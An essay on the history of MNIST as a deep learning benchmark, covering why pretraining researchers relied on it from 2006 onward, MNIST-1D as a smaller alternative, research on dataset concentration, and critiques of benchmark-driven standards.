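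Some people working on AI safety have suggested a similar check. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, a forum post, proposes that a method meant for powerful future systems should also work at the scale of MNIST, and that researchers should drop ideas that fail there. The post calls this thinking "flawed, and yet helpful". Mixup illustrates the flaw, because this rule would have rejected it. An easy dataset can show that a method does not work at all, but it leaves a good method almost no room to show an improvement.

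Small datasets are more useful for understanding a method than for ranking it. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, compared small datasets to fruit flies, which geneticists study because they breed quickly and cost little. Training a good MNIST classifier takes less than a minute, so one person can repeat an experiment many times, changing one thing at a time. But Greydanus thought MNIST was too easy, too large for this purpose, and too hard to modify, because researchers cannot adjust the noise or the position of the digits in a fixed set of images.

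His replacement, MNIST-1D, is a program that generates examples. It starts with ten hand-made curves, each of 12 points, that resemble the digits when plotted. To make each example, it adds blank space to a curve, moves, stretches and tilts it, adds smoothed noise, and reduces the result to 40 numbers, about a twentieth of the size of an MNIST image. The standard version has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

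| Method | MNIST error (%) | MNIST-1D error (%) | MNIST-1D error, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 68 | 68 |
| Fully connected network | under 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Convolutional network | under 1 | 6 | 44 |
| Human expert | under 1 | 4 | about 70 |

The error of under 1% for a fully connected network on MNIST is generous, since plain networks of this kind had errors of about 1.6% before dropout, but the differences on MNIST-1D are so large that this hardly matters. For the last column, Greydanus shuffled the 40 numbers of every example in the same way, as in permutation-invariant MNIST. As expected, this hurt only the convolutional network, which then did worse than the fully connected one. The experiment therefore measures, in a few minutes of computing, how much a network gains from information about which inputs are neighbours.

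In a two-day investigation, Greydanus used MNIST-1D to study "lottery tickets", small networks found inside larger ones. To find one, researchers train a network, remove its smallest weights, return the others to their starting values, and train again. On MNIST-1D, a network with 92% of its weights removed did better than the full network. It kept this advantage when he reversed every signal, which leaves neighbouring points together, but lost much more of it when he shuffled the points. The surviving first-layer weights were also next to one another more often than expected by chance. He concluded that pruning had partly reproduced the local connections that designers build into convolutional networks.

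Greydanus and Kobak reported in a later version of the work, *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2024), that all their experiments could run within minutes, often without a graphics card. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) compares network designs on MNIST-1D, and Fregonara and colleagues used the dataset in 2026 to train thousands of models for their study of tuning on the test set.

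One main objection to this kind of work is that researchers choose standard datasets out of habit. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 papers that used MNIST and 15 that used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages. They argued that researchers rarely examine whether a standard dataset suits their purpose, and none of the 20 Newsgroups papers did so in depth. They assessed MNIST favorably because they found its labels well defined, but clear labels do not make digits a suitable test for a method intended for something else.

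The other objection is that results from a small dataset may not transfer, as one of Greydanus's own experiments shows. He used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. On MNIST-1D it clearly beat rectified linear units and other standard choices. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ranked only in the middle by final test loss. It was still especially good at lowering the training loss early on, which he had trained it to do on MNIST-1D.

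## Why researchers relied on one small dataset

Researchers relied on MNIST most in 2006 and early 2007, when it was the only dataset on which anyone had compared the new deep networks with the best other classifiers. Even then, they also used other data. Between 2006 and 2011, papers on pretraining reported experiments on the following datasets:

| Kind of data | Datasets | Years |
|---|---|---|
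| Text | Reuters news stories, 20 Newsgroups, restaurant reviews | 2006–2011 |
| Tables of measurements | Abalone, cotton prices | 2006–2007 |
| Artificial images | curves, rectangles, convex shapes, Shapeset | 2006–2010 |
| Photographs | faces, Berkeley patches, NORB toys, CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 2006–2011 |
| Sound | TIMIT speech, music clips, Bing voice queries | 2009–2011 |

Researchers used MNIST longest for comparing headline error rates, up to the dropout results of 2012, and for experiments that needed hundreds of training runs, such as the 2010 study of random seeds.

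Nobody seems to have counted what share of deep learning papers used MNIST in these years. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, were the first to measure dataset use across the field, but the catalogue they used has few papers from before 2015.

### The published scores

In their 2006 paper, Hinton and colleagues said they chose MNIST because it was public and results for many methods were already available, which made it "ideal for evaluating new pattern recognition methods". Their comparison table lists 13 results besides their own, most of them from other groups. A new dataset would have had no earlier results to compare against. When Larochelle and colleagues created their harder tasks in 2007, they had to train every rival method themselves.

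An earlier collection of handwriting had already shown the value of shared data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs collected 1,800 letters and digits from 50 people around 1960 and put them on punch cards. They used them to test a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, and it got only 19.6% right. Other laboratories asked for copies of the collection. Highleyman called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a formal standard should be more complete.

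Orr and Kang argue that datasets often become benchmarks informally. One team picks a convenient dataset and succeeds with it, and later teams have to use the same data to show that their methods are better. MNIST after 2006 fits this pattern. A group with a new form of pretraining needed an MNIST score so that readers could compare it with the DBN's 1.25%, whatever the group thought of the dataset. The published scores therefore help explain why researchers first chose MNIST and why they kept using it. This explanation also has the best support, because Hinton and colleagues gave it at the time.

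### Computing time and pixel values

The 2006 DBN took about a week to train on MNIST with one processor. In 2007, the Montreal group used at least fifty runs to tune one deep model. At a week each, fifty runs would have taken a single machine almost a year. Slow fine-tuning was also part of the reason Hinton and colleagues had not tried training the DBN on distorted digits.

Computing time explains why they needed a small dataset, but not why they chose MNIST over USPS. USPS was smaller, with images of 256 pixels instead of 784, and the group had used it for preliminary experiments.

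The pixel values also suited the model, because the group could treat grey levels as probabilities for on-off units. In their conclusion, Hinton and colleagues listed as a limitation that the model was "designed for images in which nonbinary values can be treated as probabilities", and noted that natural images are not of this kind.

On other data, the effect of pretraining could depend on the type of visible unit. *Deep Architectures for Baby AI* (Bengio, 2007), a set of summer school slides, compares two types on the Abalone shellfish data. The squared error without pretraining was 4.2. Unsupervised pretraining barely changed it with Gaussian units, which can take any value, but raised it to 4.47 with binary units.

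The slides also show that the limitation did not last. By 2007 the Montreal group had Gaussian units and another type for values between 0 and 1, which it used for its digits on photographs. Binary units are a good explanation for the use of MNIST in the first DBN experiment, but not for why researchers were still comparing MNIST scores years later.

### The rivalry with support vector machines

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and computational analysis, reports that SVMs quickly became very popular in machine learning in the mid-1990s because they combined good results with attractive statistical guarantees. Deep networks had no comparable guarantees for classification, so their supporters needed good scores.

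The 2006 paper treats the SVM as the DBN's main competitor, calling it the only standard technique to come close. DeCoste and Schölkopf had used MNIST to show what their SVMs could do, so people who favoured SVMs could hardly dismiss it as an unfair test. This plausibly made MNIST attractive, but the 2006 paper does not give it as a reason.

If the choice was strategic, it suited the audience better than the theory. Bengio's slides set out a mathematical case against SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum over its training examples x_i:

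f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i)

K is close to 1 when x is near x_i and close to 0 when x is far away, so each example affects the result only near x_i. If a straight line crosses the boundary between two classes at least 2k times, the classifier needs at least k examples.

The argument is strongest for classes that are thoroughly mixed. MNIST's classes are well separated, so the theory gives no reason to expect an SVM to do badly there. A narrow win on a task that suited SVMs could impress people who used them, but it was weak evidence for the theory.

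Benchmark scores had persuaded sceptics before. In 1987 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its first speech recognition competition, which Koch and Peterson describe as the start of formal benchmarking in AI. A statistical system, of a type linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat one built from hand-written rules, and the next year it won decisively against more competitors.

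The MNIST results mattered mainly because they persuaded a small group of researchers that deep networks were worth working on, but they did not change minds in the wider field. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a widely understood benchmark began to change minds. He means ImageNet, where a deep network won by a wide margin in 2012.

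### The alternatives before 2009

Many other datasets were available. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, David Aha had set up the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning datasets, as a graduate student. But Larochelle and colleagues thought many of its tasks lacked the kind of complexity that deep networks were meant to handle.

NORB, the collection of photographs of toys, was a more serious candidate. LeCun's group had introduced it in 2004, and SVMs did poorly on it, so it offered more room for improvement than MNIST. But fully connected deep networks needed too much memory at its full image size. Researchers therefore had few datasets that these networks could handle and that other researchers would find interesting. CIFAR-10, with its 32-by-32-pixel photographs, helped fill this gap in 2009.

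Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also crowd onto a few datasets when they have plenty to choose from. Koch and colleagues measured this with data from Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. They studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use the same coefficient to measure inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, x_i is the number of times papers use dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

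G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n² x̄)

They multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median task scored 0.60 in 2020. A task with three datasets would get that score if papers used one of them 22 times and the other two 4 times each.

Dataset use became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020. The coefficient rose by 0.113 in a statistical model that adjusted for the size and age of each task, though the trend was weaker in language processing. A lack of new datasets did not cause the increase. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been made for that task, but the median share of papers using datasets borrowed from other tasks was 57.8%. In computer vision, that median share was 71.9%.

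Koch and colleagues think some concentration is healthy, because a field needs common measures. They also expect concentration in a field that rewards the best score on an established dataset, since researchers who want recognition have good reason to use a dataset others recognise. Their figures cannot show why anyone chose MNIST in 2006, but they make the published scores a more convincing explanation than scarcity alone. The figures also suggest that the pretraining groups behaved much like other machine learning researchers.

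### Toronto, Montreal and New York

Most of the early papers on pretraining came from three groups, led by Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York. Koch and Peterson place the three in a small core of collaborators who had kept neural network research going since the 1980s. LeCun helped make MNIST, and he and Bengio worked on the 1998 paper that made it well known. Their co-author Léon Bottou later helped write the InfiniteMNIST program that the Montreal group used in its 2010 study.

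LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, was also involved in publishing the 2006 DBN paper, which reported the best-known result on the dataset. Its first page carries the line "Communicated by Yann Le Cun", which indicates that he had a part in the journal's handling of it, and the acknowledgements thank him and several others for helpful discussions.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also connected the groups. Hinton was a fellow of the institute, and Bengio presented at its 2007 summer school. The DBN paper acknowledges funding from a Canadian research council, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and two other bodies, and mentions the institute only for Hinton's fellowship, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the institute paid for the MNIST results. The institute also funded the labelling of CIFAR-10, an alternative to MNIST.

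These connections help explain how reliance on MNIST could spread. People who already knew a dataset's history and best scores could quickly judge a new result on it, and students entering the field would have picked up the same tests from their supervisors. The connections do not prove favouritism. SVM researchers also had ties to MNIST and used it for their own results. The dataset came from Bell Labs, where Vladimir Vapnik was developing the theory behind SVMs. Corinna Cortes, who distributed it with LeCun and Christopher Burges, had published the standard form of the SVM with Vapnik in 1995.

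The DBN paper did not obviously serve LeCun's interests either. In its comparison table, a convolutional network, the type he had championed, has the lowest error rate on ordinary MNIST, but the permutation-invariant task excludes such networks. Showing favouritism would require evidence that editors or reviewers treated papers using MNIST more favourably than similar papers using other data, and no such evidence has emerged.

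Machine learning researchers also commonly depend on datasets from a few institutions. Koch and colleagues traced 43,140 uses of datasets and found that more than half involved datasets introduced by twelve institutions. They worry that this gives a few wealthy organisations too much influence over what the field studies, although they did not test whether it does.

### The fruit fly defence

The defence of MNIST as a model organism extends Greydanus's comparison of small datasets to fruit flies. Biologists study fruit flies because they are cheap and quick to breed, laboratories can share strains, and a century of earlier work makes new results easier to interpret, not because the flies resemble people. MNIST has similar advantages, since everyone has identical files and researchers know a great deal about what ordinary methods do with the digits.

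In the 2010 study of pretraining, the best example of this kind of work, Erhan and colleagues trained 2,400 networks for one experiment alone. If each had taken a week, as the 2006 DBN did, a single processor would have needed 46 years. Measuring the effect of random seeds so thoroughly was practical only because the dataset was small.

The comparison with fruit flies is less convincing as a defence of the contest for low error rates, because geneticists don't compete to breed the best fly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which describes MNIST as a former proving ground for new techniques, divides a predictive benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Erhan and colleagues needed the first three but not the leaderboard, because they wanted to explain a difference rather than set a record.

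Geneticists also check whether a finding in flies holds in other animals. The pretraining researchers only sometimes checked their findings on other datasets, and the results varied. Krizhevsky, for instance, found no benefit from a second pretrained layer on CIFAR-10. Later users of MNIST seldom discussed whether it suited their purpose. Of the 15 MNIST papers that Cech and colleagues reviewed, all from 2015 or later, only two analysed this, and one was Yadav and Bottou's study of the dataset itself.

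Moritz Hardt defends competition on benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. In his view, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". The abstract of his 2025 book, on the institute's website, lists the usual objections to benchmarks: static tests narrow people's goals, competition encourages gaming, and results often fail to carry over to the real world.

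He defends benchmarks largely because rankings often stay the same even when scores change. The recovered MNIST digits support this, since Yadav and Bottou found that the order of classifiers barely changed. But the pretraining researchers wanted to know how to train deep networks in general, and a correct ranking of digit classifiers helps with that only if the reasons for the ranking also apply to other tasks.

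### What clean digits rewarded

The main criticism of MNIST is that it favoured methods suited to clean, centred, nearly black-and-white images. Its makers started with digits already separated from their neighbours, then scaled and centred each one, which is much of the work a practical reading system has to do.

Centring the digits particularly helped fully connected networks. Each digit sits in a 20-by-20-pixel box, which could be placed in 81 positions (9 × 9) within the 28-by-28-pixel image. If the digits had appeared in all of them, a fully connected network would have had to learn the same stroke again at each position, because every pixel has its own weights. A convolutional network would have handled this variation much better, because it reuses its weights across the image.

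Hinton and colleagues acknowledged in the conclusion of their 2006 paper that the model assumes the object has already been separated from its surroundings, and that it has no systematic way of handling changes such as a shift in position. Neither weakness hurt its performance much on MNIST, so a reader who saw only the error rate could easily have expected too much of the same network on ordinary photographs.

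It is less clear that clean images helped DBNs beat SVMs. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so it also benefits from centring and empty backgrounds. In the Montreal group's tests, the two methods performed about equally well on plain digits, and the DBN did clearly better when random noise or photographs filled the background. Among pretraining methods, though, MNIST did favour binary RBMs over models designed for continuous values. The permutation-invariant task also hid the main advantage of convolutional networks.

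### Who chooses the test

Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that this sort of bias is hard to avoid. They use the term "model-type" for a broad family of methods, such as SVMs or deep networks. When a model-type becomes popular, they argue, the standards that favor it become popular too. Researchers committed to different model-types may then disagree about which problems matter, so no single comparison can settle which model-type is better.

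Dotan and Milli use ImageNet as their example. In 2012 the only deep network in its competition had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the previous 16 months, but those wins had far less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think one reason for the difference was ImageNet's size. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 classes, whereas PASCAL VOC, a better-established competition, had 19,737 images in 20 classes. In their account, the 2012 result persuaded people both to use deep networks and to judge methods by their performance with huge amounts of data and computing power.

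Dotan and Milli add that such standards carry social values. Tests that require expensive hardware give rich companies an advantage and use a lot of energy, and tests that require vast amounts of data can conflict with privacy. Their argument is philosophical and based on one case, and they did not measure how often standards change in this way.

Little of the social criticism applies to MNIST, which anyone with an ordinary computer could use, but the point about standards does, because the permutation-invariant rule suited the aims of the people who adopted it. Someone looking for a general learning method could regard the DBN's 1.25% error rate as progress, while someone who wanted to read postcodes would have pointed out that a convolutional network had already reached 0.4%. Both would have been right by their own standards, and no one could choose between those standards from the scores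 alone.

Koch and Peterson make a broader argument about using accuracy to measure success. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it. Tables of final scores gradually replaced these graphs. The 2006 DBN paper has such a table but no learning curve, although the amount of labelled data later turned out to strongly affect whether pretraining helped.

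Koch and Peterson find that peer review and theory still counted in machine learning research in the 2000s, and the DBN paper gave a good deal of space to a proof. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page about current research at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks the only mechanism that moderates machine learning research, which is too strong a claim for the 2000s.

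In their view, the emphasis on accuracy eventually produced a "monoculture" of ever-larger deep networks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, summarises their evidence that SVMs, boosting and Bayesian networks faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They blame this partly on benchmarks that reward scale. MNIST is a poor example of such a benchmark. In 2006 it helped an unfashionable method get attention, and the SVM misclassified only 15 more test digits than that method, so MNIST scores were not a strong reason to abandon SVMs.
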